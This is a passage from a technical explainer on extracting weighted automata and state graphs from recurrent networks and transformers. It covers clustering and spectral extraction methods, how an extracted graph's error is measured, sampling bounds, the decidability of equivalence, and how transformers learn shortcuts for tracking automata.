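In the example, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping *p* and *q* changes the result, here to 0.45 bits. The divergence is infinite if the automaton assigns zero probability to something to which the network assigns a positive probability. An automaton with negative weights can also assign a string a negative "probability", which has no logarithm. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by measuring how far *p* and *q* each are from their average.

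### Clustering activations and counting transitions

The simplest way to fill in the matrices is to count. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Zhang, Du and colleagues used k-means clusters of a network's activation vectors as states, as earlier extraction methods did. For each symbol, they counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and divided by the row total, instead of keeping only the most frequent transition. The final vector holds each label's share of the network's predictions in each cluster.

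To choose the number of clusters, they reduced each network output to a pattern made up of the top few classes and the interval between 0 and 1 that contained each class's probability. They then set the number of clusters to the number of distinct patterns in the training data.

Their baseline was a weighted version of L\* that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2019. On ten datasets from a competition in predicting the next symbol, with alphabets of 4 to 60 symbols, the counted automata chose the same symbol as the network 75% of the time on average, compared with 59% for weighted L\*. They took 54 seconds to extract, compared with 427 for weighted L\*. Weighted L\* did much better at ranking the likely symbols on two of the datasets and agreed with the network more often on a third, but it couldn't handle either of the natural-language datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried.

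*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats each cluster of activation vectors as a letter rather than a state. A nine-word film review whose vectors fall into cluster 1 three times and then cluster 0 six times becomes the string 111000000. The method arranges such strings in a prefix tree, counts how often each branch occurs, and merges two nodes if they end in the same letter and give every continuation a similar probability. Nodes with little data merge more easily because the method tolerates larger differences between them. The method starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton agrees with the network as often as the user requires, or time runs out.

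On two sets of film reviews, these automata gave the same label as the network 89% and 96% of the time. Automata that kept only the most frequent transitions agreed with it 64% and 62% of the time, and L\* ran out of time on both sets. However, the automaton's input is a string of the network's clusters rather than the words of the review, so labeling a new review requires running the network first. The last letter of that string also comes from the same vector that the network uses for its answer. The high agreement therefore shows that a few clusters preserve most of the network's answer, but not that the graph can predict that answer from the text.

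### Regression and tables of values

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, kept a weighted form of L\* but answered its equivalence queries differently. A weighted automaton's position is a row of numbers, so dividing the activation space into regions suits it poorly. They instead used regression to fit a smooth function to the network's activation vectors. Their method is for networks with a real-valued output, and Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to classifiers.

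Spectral methods don't need the model's activations. They start from a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix *p*, a column for each suffix *s*, and the model's value on the joined string *ps* in each cell. The L\* table has the same layout, but L\* needs a separate state for every distinct row, whereas a weighted automaton needs no new state for a prefix whose row is a weighted sum of other rows. The smallest weighted automaton therefore has as many states as the matrix's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

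As an example, toss a fair coin until the second head and write down an *a* for each tail. The string of *n* *a*'s has probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², and the table begins like this:

| Prefix | Nothing added | *a* added | *aa* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| *a* | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| *aa* | 3/16 | 1/8 | 5/64 |

The row for *aa* equals the row for *a* minus a quarter of the row for the empty prefix. The same rule produces every later row, so two states are enough. Using this rule as the arrows gives one machine, and following the coin gives another. Both start in state A:

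| Weight | Machine from the table | Machine from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 1/2 |
| A to B | 1 | 1/4 |
| B to A | −1/4 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | 1/2 |
| ending in A | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ending in B | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the coin machine, state A means that no head has come up, and state B means that one has. The arrow from A to B has weight 1/4 because it stands for a head followed by a tail. The other machine gives every string the same value as the coin machine does, but no event in the coin-tossing corresponds to returning to A with weight −1/4. A minimal DFA is unique except for the names of its states, but any invertible change of coordinates turns a minimal weighted automaton into another minimal one with the same values. Matching a model's outputs exactly therefore doesn't determine which states and arrows to draw.

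The Hankel matrix of a trained network may have infinite rank. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) gives recurrent networks as an example. In practice, researchers cut the matrix to a finite size and use singular value decomposition to find the *r* directions that account for most of it. Discarding the rest gives an automaton with *r* states. The arrows for a symbol σ come from a second matrix, where the cell for prefix *p* and suffix *s* holds the model's value on *pσs*. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce et al., 2021) studies how to find the best automaton of a chosen size, but its solution is for one-letter alphabets.

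### Rare words and lost context

Counting works badly for rare words. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) called this problem transition sparsity in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the *i*-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/*i*. In a text of *N* words, *m* of them different, the median word occurs about 2*N*/(*m* ln *m*) times. In a dataset of news headlines with 205,927 words, 20,317 of them different, that is about twice. Two occurrences leave at least 38 rows of a 40-state matrix without data.

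If a word never occurred in a given state, its transition matrix has an empty row for that state. Filling such rows with zeros gives a whole sentence zero weight as soon as it contains a rare word. Filling them uniformly, so that every next state is equally likely, avoids this but ignores the word's meaning. Zhang and colleagues used the row of the most similar word that had occurred in the same state. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead used the same word's behaviour in similar states, and let the automaton stay in its current state with probability 1 − β.

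In the paper's example, a word led from state 1 to state 1 once and to state 2 three times. It led from state 2 to states 1 and 2 once each, and it never occurred in state 3. State 1 is closer to state 3 than state 2 is, so state 1's counts get twice the weight. The combined counts are 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which gives a borrowed row of (0.3, 0.7, 0). With β = 0.5, half the probability stays in state 3, and the row becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

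Wei and colleagues' other problem is context loss, where merging many activation vectors into one state erases what the network remembered about earlier words. The toy machine's handling of "not good" is a small case of it. Their remedy replaces every matrix *E* by

α · identity + (1 − α) · E,

so that the automaton stays in its current state with an additional probability α. With α = 0.4, the value of "not good" falls from 0.71 to 0.59, which is closer to the truth but still on the wrong side of one half. The remedy keeps only a fading average of the past. At this setting, the effect of a word five steps back has a share of about 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues had used pairs of consecutive clusters as states, which records one step of context exactly. This raised average agreement on their ten next-symbol datasets from 75% to 83%, but extraction took about six times as long.

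Wei and colleagues also created more text from which to count, by replacing words with near-synonyms or with an "unknown" marker. They tested all three remedies on LSTMs trained on the headlines, which have seven topics, and on Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not:

| Automaton | Agreement, headlines | Divergence, headlines | Agreement, comments | Divergence, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty rows filled with zeros | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
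| filled uniformly | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| filled from similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| with the context remedy as well | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| with the extra text as well | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

Agreement is the share of test sentences with the same top label, and divergence is Jensen–Shannon divergence. The context remedy improved the labels but made the probabilities less accurate, because an automaton that often stays in the same state changes its output too little. The complete method gained 24 points over uniform filling on headlines and 8 on comments. Part of that gain came from the context remedy and the extra text, which also raised the uniform baseline to 76% on headlines and 91% on comments. With everything else equal, borrowing from similar states accounts for 8 points on headlines and 3 on comments. Wei and colleagues didn't run Zhang and colleagues'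 synonym method on the same networks, but it had reached 77% on headlines and 86% on comments with other LSTMs.

### From transformers to weighted automata

These experiments all used recurrent networks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to transformers, but only in theory. Its proofs cover a transformer with a single attention layer, defined without the feed-forward layers and position codes of real language models.

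The first step of the argument is to rewrite attention as a recurrence. At the last token, attention compares that token's query vector with a key vector for every token so far and averages the tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to better matches. A recurrent network can compute this average one token at a time if it stores the average so far and the logarithm of the total weight. (The published formulas divide by the total weight twice, and leaving out the final division corrects them.) But the recurrence needs the last token's query from the start, so its intermediate vectors are not the ones the transformer computed at earlier positions, and they don't show that the transformer moves from state to state as it reads.

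The next step applies the spectral method to all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ tokens. By the theorem, if the table has rank *r*, the resulting *r*-state automaton matches the model exactly on strings of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, the error on these strings is at most a constant times the size of the discarded part of the table. The existence of a matching automaton isn't surprising, since a weighted automaton with enough states can match any model on finitely many strings. Knowing how few states are enough for a real language model would be more informative, but Agarwal and colleagues don't measure this.

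With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, there are about 2.5 billion prefixes, and the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method's exponential complexity kept them from trying it on real transformers.

They also propose a statistical test that uses samples from a language model to check whether its distribution over strings is close to that of a reference automaton. The theorem states that, with high probability, the test will accept every model whose distance from the automaton is below ε and reject every model whose distance is above ε. No test can do this with a fixed number of samples, because models just below and just above ε produce almost identical samples. A workable version would need a gap between the distances it must accept and those it must reject. The test also has not been tried on any transformer.

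### How much of the graph a reader sees

Dong and colleagues draw a graph of an automaton extracted from a GRU trained on short film reviews. The automaton has five states, two of which are the labels "positive" and "negative". For the nine-word review above, the path ends in a state from which the probability of reaching "positive" is 0.85. A reader can follow this path once the network has supplied the clusters.

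They also used their automata to detect adversarial texts, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network make a mistake. They flagged a text as suspicious if the automaton gave little support to the network's label. The table shows the results for the GRUs, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Clusters | States, short reviews | Detection score | States, IMDB reviews | Detection score |
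|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.78 | 46 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.82 | 46 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.84 | 567 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 48 | 0.85 | 1,505 | 0.92 |

Detection was worst with the smallest graphs and improved with size up to a point. On short reviews, 12 states worked nearly as well as 48. But on the IMDB reviews, good detection took at least 46 states, which is a lot to follow in a diagram where every arrow has a probability.

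Zhang and colleagues print no graph of their text classifiers, only a small part of one matrix. In their example, the automaton reads the headline "recipes for health roasted leeks". Before "health", 0.89 of its weight is in one state, whose most likely topic is US news. After "health", 0.54 is in a second state and 0.44 is in a third, whose topic is health with probability 0.94. This excerpt is easy to interpret, but it covers only three of the 42 states and one word. With one 42-by-42 matrix for each of 17,317 words, the full set has about 30.5 million entries. Agarwal and colleagues extracted no automaton, so they draw only a textbook one over two letters.

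None of these four papers tested whether the automaton helped people understand the network. DeepSeer, an interactive tool from 2023, does show users a state diagram of a text classifier.

Wei and colleagues say that with such a large alphabet, the extracted rules "are difficult to grasp and interpret". They list words instead, scoring each by how much it shifts the prediction, averaged over all the states. The top words for health include "disease", "cancer" and "exercise". They also used the matrices to find words that are close in meaning but move the automaton differently, such as "exercise" and "sports". The network also distinguished them. It labelled "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health with 98.9% probability, but when "sports" replaced "exercise", it labelled the sentence as sport with 92.7% probability. The automaton therefore helped to find a weakness in the network without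 anyone having to read its graph. But averaging over states removes order and memory from the explanation, so "not" has the same score whatever comes before or after it.

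## How wrong can a state graph be, and how is its error measured?

Most extraction experiments score a graph by how often it agrees with the network on test strings. A graph with a high score can still be useless if one of the answers is rare, and most of its traces can still be wrong if they are long.

### Rare answers

If a network accepts 1% of the test strings, a one-state machine that rejects everything agrees with it on 99% of them, but nobody could use that machine to find a string the network accepts. The imbalance can be even greater for a small language such as Tomita's grammar 2, which contains only one of the 1,024 strings of length 10. Merrill and Tsilivis got an over-merged automaton for this grammar that accepted only the empty string. It would agree with a perfect network on 99.9% of the length-10 strings.

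Precision and recall reveal this failure. Precision is the share of the graph's accepted strings that the network also accepts, and recall is the share of the network's accepted strings that the graph also accepts. Suppose the network accepts 100 of 10,000 strings, the graph accepts 80, and 60 of those strings are accepted by both. Agreement is 99.4%, barely better than the 99% achieved by a graph that rejects everything. But the first graph has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, while the graph that rejects everything has a recall of zero. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 for the first graph. *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning* used F1 to compare automata extracted from a classifier of handwritten digits.

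The measured error also depends on the lengths of the test strings. If a tester draws uniformly from all strings of 0s and 1s with up to 28 symbols, about half the sample will have exactly 28 symbols, and only about one string in 262,000 will have 10 or fewer. A graph could be wrong on all of these short strings and its measured accuracy would barely change. When Weiss and colleagues checked their trained networks, they drew up to 1,000 strings at each of the lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. They also reported the accuracy of the extracted automata for each length.

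### Long traces

Someone who uses a graph to follow a run needs every step to be right. If each step is independently right with probability 0.99, all the steps in a 100-step trace are right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

However, independence between errors is a strong assumption. With runs of 100 steps and a per-step accuracy of 99%, 99% of the traces are entirely correct if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, but none are if every run contains exactly one error. Per-step accuracy therefore can't replace a count of entirely correct traces.

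Whether an early error affects the final answer depends on the graph. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of error. In the automaton for strings that end in *a*, the state depends only on the last symbol, so an error lasts only until the next symbol arrives, and the final state is right 99% of the time at any length. In the parity automaton, an error persists until a second error cancels it, so the final state after 100 steps is right with probability (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 57%.

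The automaton for "no three 0s in a row" lies between these cases. A miscount of the 0s normally lasts only until the next 1, but if the miscount has already sent the graph to the dead-end state, no later symbol can get the graph out. In general, an error ends when later inputs lead the right and wrong states to the same state.

A tester can also accidentally hide accumulated errors by resetting the graph before each step to the state that matches the network's current activations, which removes any earlier error. The alternative is to start the graph once and let it run on the input alone. A reader who wants to predict the network without running it needs this second test. The automata of Dong and colleagues read the network's own clusters at every step, so their agreement scores are closer to results from a test with resets.

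### When merging is exact

Merging states always discards something, but it need not cause errors. For Markov chains, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the exact condition, which they called lumpability. Let *p(i, k)* be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *k*, and let the nodes of the smaller graph be groups of states. The merge is exact when, for every pair of nodes *T* and *U* and any two states *i* and *j* in *T*,

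Σ p(i, k) = Σ p(j, k), with both sums over the states k in U.

All members of a node must have the same total probability of moving to each other node, though they may differ in which member of that node they move to. This condition covers only single steps, but it is enough for longer runs, because two members that have the same probabilities for the next node also have the same probabilities for the node after that, and so on.

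Lumpability does for random transitions what the Myhill–Nerode rule does for deterministic ones. If the transitions depend on input symbols, all states in a node must have the same total probability of moving to each node, for each symbol separately. If the states have outputs, those in the same node must also share an output. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou's probabilistic bisimulation extends lumpability to such systems.

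The following chain breaks the condition:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we merge a and b into one node. State a moves to c with probability 0.9 and state b with probability 0.1, so the merge isn't exact. In the long run the chain spends a third of its time in each state, so on average it leaves the merged node with probability (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The merged graph therefore has an arrow to c and a loop, each marked 0.5.

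This graph reproduces the one-step frequencies exactly. It also gives the right average length for a visit to the merged node, which is two time steps in both chains. But the lengths of individual visits are distributed very differently. In the original chain, every visit begins in a and has a 0.9 chance of ending at the next step. Otherwise the chain enters b and tends to stay there. The chance of staying in the merged node for ten steps after entry is therefore 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, compared with 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, in the merged graph.

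| Steps spent in the merged node after entry | True probability | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| at least 2 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| at least 4 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| at least 10 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| at least 20 | 0.014 | 0.000001 |

If b were a state in which a system gets stuck, the graph would overestimate the frequency of stays of at least one step by a factor of about five and underestimate the frequency of ten-step stays by a factor of about forty.

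A one-step test misses the merged node's error if the tester averages the probabilities before comparing them with the graph's. The overall frequency of leaving the node matches the graph's 0.5, so the measured error is zero. If the tester can see the true probabilities at each step, as with a network that outputs them, the comparison is between 0.5 and either 0.9 or 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.53 bits at every step from the merged node, so averaging the divergences preserves the error.

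### Testing how far back the dependence goes

A tester who has only a log of visited nodes can still detect this fault. The merged graph is a first-order Markov chain, so the simplest test is to check whether the next node also depends on the node before the current one.

In the example, the chain's probability of staying in the merged node depends on where it was one step ago. If it was in c, it must now be in a, so it stays with probability 0.1. If it was already in the merged node, it must now be in b, so it stays with probability 0.9. The first-order graph gives 0.5 in both cases.

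A short log is enough to detect such a large difference. Of 60 steps, about 40 start in the merged node, 20 of them just after c. These are the typical counts:

| Previous node | Stays | Leaves | First-order graph expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | 18 | 10 and 10 |
| merged node | 18 | 2 | 10 and 10 |

The chi-squared statistic sums (observed − expected)²/expected over the four counts, giving 4 × 8²/10 = 25.6. If the first-order graph were right, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. In this case the test also suggests how to repair the graph. Splitting the merged node according to the previous node recovers a and b and makes the graph exact.

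A second-order test can't detect dependencies that appear only further back. Suppose each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s copies the symbol three places earlier with probability 0.9 and is the opposite symbol otherwise. The two symbols just before it don't help predict it, so a second-order test finds a probability of 0.5 in every case and detects no fault. A test that looks three symbols back finds the 0.9. If a model changes its behaviour after ten consecutive failures, a test may have to look ten or more steps back in the log.

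Tests on longer sequences of nodes soon run out of data. A graph with 42 nodes, like the one Zhang and colleagues extracted from a headline classifier, has up to 1,764 pairs of consecutive nodes and 74,088 triples, and each must occur several times before its frequencies are reliable. A graph may pass a test on sparse data only because there was too little data to detect a difference. With a very large log, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference (here 0.1 against 0.9) is more informative than the significance level. The same tests apply to logs of agents' actions.

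A tester with access to the network can check a merge directly by swapping one member of a group for another. *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning* does this for groups of inputs. To turn an image into a string, the method sorts pixel values into intervals, numbers the intervals from 0, and replaces each block of pixels with the sum of its pixels' interval numbers. With two intervals, the sum is the number of bright pixels. The version with the best F1 score used two intervals and blocks of 1 × 28 pixels, so two different rows of a digit become the same symbol if they have the same number of bright pixels.

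To check such a grouping, the method replaces some values or blocks by others with the same symbol and runs the classifier again. The network is "σ-safe" on a set of images if its answer changes for at most a fraction σ of them. This measures abstraction error before a graph is built. If two inputs have the same symbols but the network gives them different answers, no automaton that reads those symbols can match the network on both.

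### How many random strings are enough?

L\* needs an equivalence test for each automaton it proposes. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed how to replace that test with random sampling. The tester chooses a tolerated error ε and a tolerated risk δ. At the *i*-th test, the tester draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings, rounded up, and compares the automaton with the network on each. If they agree on all of them, the algorithm stops and returns the automaton. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and L\* continues.

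With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes (2.996 + 0.693)/0.01 = 368.9, rounded up to 369 strings. The second takes 439 and the tenth takes 993. Reducing the error tenfold makes each test about ten times larger, but reducing the risk from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 230 strings to each test. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states.

If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings, it passes a test of *r* random strings with probability less than (1 − ε)ʳ, which is at most e^(−εr). The formula makes this at most δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These bounds add up to no more than δ, however many tests the algorithm needs. Later tests are larger because each new automaton is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck.

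The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the tester drew the strings. An example of Angluin's shows how weak it can be for rare strings. Suppose the target language contains a single unknown string of *n* bits. A learner that has to find it exactly by equivalence queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, more than a million for *n* = 20. A learner that only has to be approximately correct can draw a sample whose size grows linearly with *n* and, if the target string isn't in it, return any string that hasn't appeared. Under the uniform distribution on 20-bit strings, a wrong guess disagrees with the target on only two of the 1,048,576 strings, so it satisfies the guarantee even though it misses the only string in the language.

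The same happens with a network that accepts one string in a thousand. A machine that rejects everything passes a test of 369 strings with probability 0.999³⁶⁹, about 69%. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the machine's 0.1% error is well below the tolerated 1%. Random search did badly in the balanced-parentheses experiment for a similar reason.

The guarantee extends to other inputs only if they are similar enough to the test inputs. If no string is more than *c* times as likely in use as it was in the test, the error in use is at most *c* × ε. When the test strings are uniformly random and the model is used on real text, *c* is so large that the bound is uninformative.

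### Sampling tests on networks

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) proposed Bounded-L\*, an algorithm that builds an approximately correct automaton from a neural network. It uses random samples in place of L\*'s equivalence queries. Even with this change, L\* might never stop if no finite automaton matches the network, so Bounded-L\* stops when an automaton exceeds a set number of states or the queries become too long. Mayr (2019) extended this work in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*.

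The algorithm may then return an automaton that failed its last test. Mayr worked out what the failed test still shows. If the automaton and network disagree on *k* of *r* strings, the error is below

(1/(r − k)) (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ))

with confidence 1 − δ, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* strings out of *r*. With 5 disagreements among 369 strings and δ = 0.05, this gives 7.6%. The formula is cautious, because its derivation drops a factor that makes several disagreements less likely. An exact binomial calculation for a single test gives about 2.8%. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, later derived a bound of the same kind that applies to any outcome of the algorithm and not just to one particular run.

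In one experiment, Mayr used an LSTM that had learned the language of strings ending in *a*, plus the empty string. All 100 runs of the algorithm, with various values of ε and δ, returned the correct automaton. A second LSTM, trained on 160,000 strings of up to ten symbols, had learned badly and disagreed with its target automaton on 43% of a test set. With ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of ten states, all 20 runs on this network reached the limit, and together they returned six different automata with 11 to 13 states. (The algorithm checks the limit only after building an automaton, so the last one can exceed it.) The measured disagreement with the network was below the calculated bound in every run, but a single run would have shown only one of the six automata.

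A sampling guarantee also affects what people can conclude from checking a property on the graph. Suppose a designer wants to know whether the network ever accepts a string that breaks some rule. If the extracted automaton accepts no such string and its error is at most ε, the probability that a random string breaks the rule and the network accepts it is at most ε. If the automaton does accept such a string, the network may still reject it, so the designer has to check by running the string through the network.

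Mayr and colleagues avoid such false alarms by learning the violations directly. They apply L\* to the set of strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids, answering each membership query by checking the string against both the network and the rule. If the learned automaton accepts any string, the L\* table already contains one on which the network breaks the rule. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes its test, the probability of a violation under the sampled distribution is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

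### Can a program decide equivalence exactly?

Checking whether two deterministic automata are equivalent takes polynomial time. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata, which can have several next states for the same symbol. All known methods for solving it can take exponential time. Comparing an automaton with a recurrent network can be even harder.

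In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied recurrent language models with one hidden layer and parameters that are exact fractions. The first group of results covers networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks give every string a weight, but the weights need not add up to 1. The second group covers "consistent" networks, whose string weights form a probability distribution. These networks can use any activation function that a computer can evaluate.

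| Networks | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Does the network give every string the same weight as a given weighted or probabilistic automaton? | undecidable |
| ReLU | How far apart are the network and the automaton, by any distance measure? | no algorithm can compute it in general |
| ReLU | Does the network give weight *c* or more to any string that a given DFA accepts? | undecidable |
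| ReLU | Do the network and the automaton agree on all strings up to a given length? | EXP-hard |
| consistent | Does any string's probability differ by more than *c* between the network and a probabilistic automaton? | decidable |
| consistent | Does any string up to a given length differ by more than *c*? | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no program gives the right answer for every network and automaton. The proof builds on an older result that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. It uses an automaton with one state and a one-letter alphabet. At each step the automaton either stops or produces another letter, each with probability one half, so a string of *n* letters has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The network simulates some program and gives the same probabilities as the automaton unless the program halts. The two are equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, so a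 general equivalence checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Computing a distance between them is impossible for the same reason, since a distance of zero means equivalence.

In the decidable case, a simple program lists strings one by one and compares their probabilities in the two models, until the listed strings have a total probability of at least 1 − *c* in both. No remaining string can then have a probability above *c* in either model, so no remaining difference can exceed *c*. But the procedure requires the network to be consistent, and Marzouk and de la Higuera cite an earlier proof that consistency is undecidable for ReLU networks.

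This procedure measures distance by the largest difference in any single string's probability, which is also a weak measure. Suppose one model generates only 20-bit strings with an even number of 1s, all equally likely, and another generates only those with an odd number, also equally likely. The two models never produce the same string, but the distance between them is only 1/2¹⁹, about 0.000002.

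Despite these results, many particular networks may be easy to check. The undecidability proof relies on numbers of unlimited precision. A network of 100 units with 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ activation vectors, so in principle a program could compare it with an automaton by exhaustive search, though no computer could finish. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the NP-hardness result extends to networks with as little as two bits per unit and weight, and to LSTMs and GRUs. They leave open whether equivalence is undecidable for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and their proofs don't cover transformers.

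*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) considers more tolerant tests, which must reject a network only if it is far from having a property. A network is far if a substantial part of its description would have to change before its function came close to having the property. For simple Boolean ReLU networks, which don't process sequences, the paper proves that the number of queries needed to test for any nearly constant function doesn't depend on the network's size.

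### What to report about a graph's error

Since no general procedure can certify a graph, readers have to rely on how its makers tested it. A useful report gives the distribution of the test strings and, for each length, the number of strings tested and the number of disagreements. "No disagreements in 369 uniformly random strings of length 20" can be checked and repeated, unlike "99% faithful". The report should also give precision and recall for any rare answer, especially if that answer is the reason for building the graph.

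To measure errors over several steps, researchers should run the graph from the start without corrections from the network. They can then report the share of traces that are right throughout and the share that end in the right state, at the lengths for which people will use the graph. If the graph is probabilistic, they should also compare how long the model and the graph stay in each node, since average frequencies can hide errors like the one in the merged chain.

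Finally, the makers should repeat the extraction with different random samples and different limits on the number of states. Noise in the training data can also change the number of states. In the *DeepDFA* (2024) experiments, L\* extraction produced too many states for Tomita's grammars 3 and 6 when the networks were trained with some wrong labels. Plotting the error against the number of states helps to show whether a graph is slightly too small or the model has no natural finite size. One more state removes the error in the merged chain, while adding states for the rotating dial described earlier only delays the first wrong answer.

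## Do transformers have internal states that a graph can describe?

A recurrent network passes everything it retains about the past through one activation vector, so that vector is the obvious place to look for states. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, and each layer updates all of them, using attention to bring in information from earlier positions. When a transformer language model produces the next word, it attends again to the whole text so far. It can store earlier results to save time, but the stored data grows with every word.

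Drawing a state graph of a transformer therefore requires choosing which vectors count as the state and finding evidence that they act as one. In the hand-built parity transformer described earlier, the answers follow the automaton's path, but no run uses the answer from the run before.

### Combining moves instead of following them

Liu, Ash and colleagues (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022) studied how a network with a few layers can track an automaton over a hundred symbols. The network has to output the automaton's state after every symbol. One solution computes each state from the previous one in a separate layer, so it needs as many layers as there are symbols. They define a shortcut as any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input.

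The most general shortcut combines moves. Each symbol sends every state somewhere, and two symbols in a row do the same. Take the automaton for "no three 0s in a row", with states A, B and C for zero, one and two 0s at the end of the string, and D for the dead end. For the string 0010, the network can build these rows:

| Piece of the string | From A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
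| 0 | B | C | D | D |
| 1 | A | A | A | D |
| 00 | C | D | D | D |
| 10 | B | B | B | D |
| 0010 | B | D | D | D |

The rows for 00 and 10 don't depend on each other, so one layer can compute both. The next layer combines them into the row for 0010, which maps the start state A to B. Each round of combining doubles the length covered, so 100 symbols take seven rounds. In the diagram, the last arrow of the trace starts from the state after 001, but the calculation for 0010 never uses that state.

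Some automata need even fewer layers:

| Automaton | Depth of the transformer |
|---|---|
| any finite automaton | grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| "solvable" automata | depends on the number of states but not on the input length |
| a walk along a line with a wall at each end | two layers, however long the line or the input |
| all other automata | no fixed depth is enough, if a standard conjecture holds |

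Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem in 1965 showing that solvable automata can be assembled from two kinds of part: counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can reset. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged isn't solvable. The conjecture in the last row is that circuits of fixed depth, even with gates that take majority votes, can't do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. Lin and Barcelo list the question as open. They also point out that if each attention head can read only the single best-matching position, no fixed depth is enough even for parity.

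In the walk along a line, a shortcut can replace a long chain of steps. A move into a wall has no effect, so the walker is always at the position of the wall it last touched plus the net number of moves since. A network that finds the last contact with a wall therefore doesn't have to track every step. Liu and colleagues saw attention heads in a trained network that seemed to find this contact, but they don't claim that their trained networks implement the constructions in their proofs.

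### Where trained shortcuts fail

The theorems show only that shortcuts exist. To find out whether training produces them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, at least one network reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. Each result is the best of 20 training runs, and training was often unstable. Memorisation can't explain the accuracy, because the networks were trained on at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

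The same networks did worse on other distributions. Each symbol in the parity training data had a 50% chance of being a 1, so a string of 100 symbols contained about 50 of them and hardly ever more than 65. If 90% of the symbols are 1s, the count usually passes 65 after about 72 symbols. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from 50%, as one would expect if the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. LSTMs kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

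The two-state parity graph would match such a transformer on more than 99% of strings like those in training. But the transformer's errors depend on the number of 1s, which the graph's nodes don't record, so the graph can't show where the errors will occur.

Transformers can learn to work step by step. When Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each intermediate state and to favour recent text, accuracy stayed perfect on the shifted distributions and the longer strings. The state is then in the text the model writes, and the model can use it at the next step.

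### Probes and activation patching

Probes are one of two main tools researchers use to find out which kind of computation a trained network performs. A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

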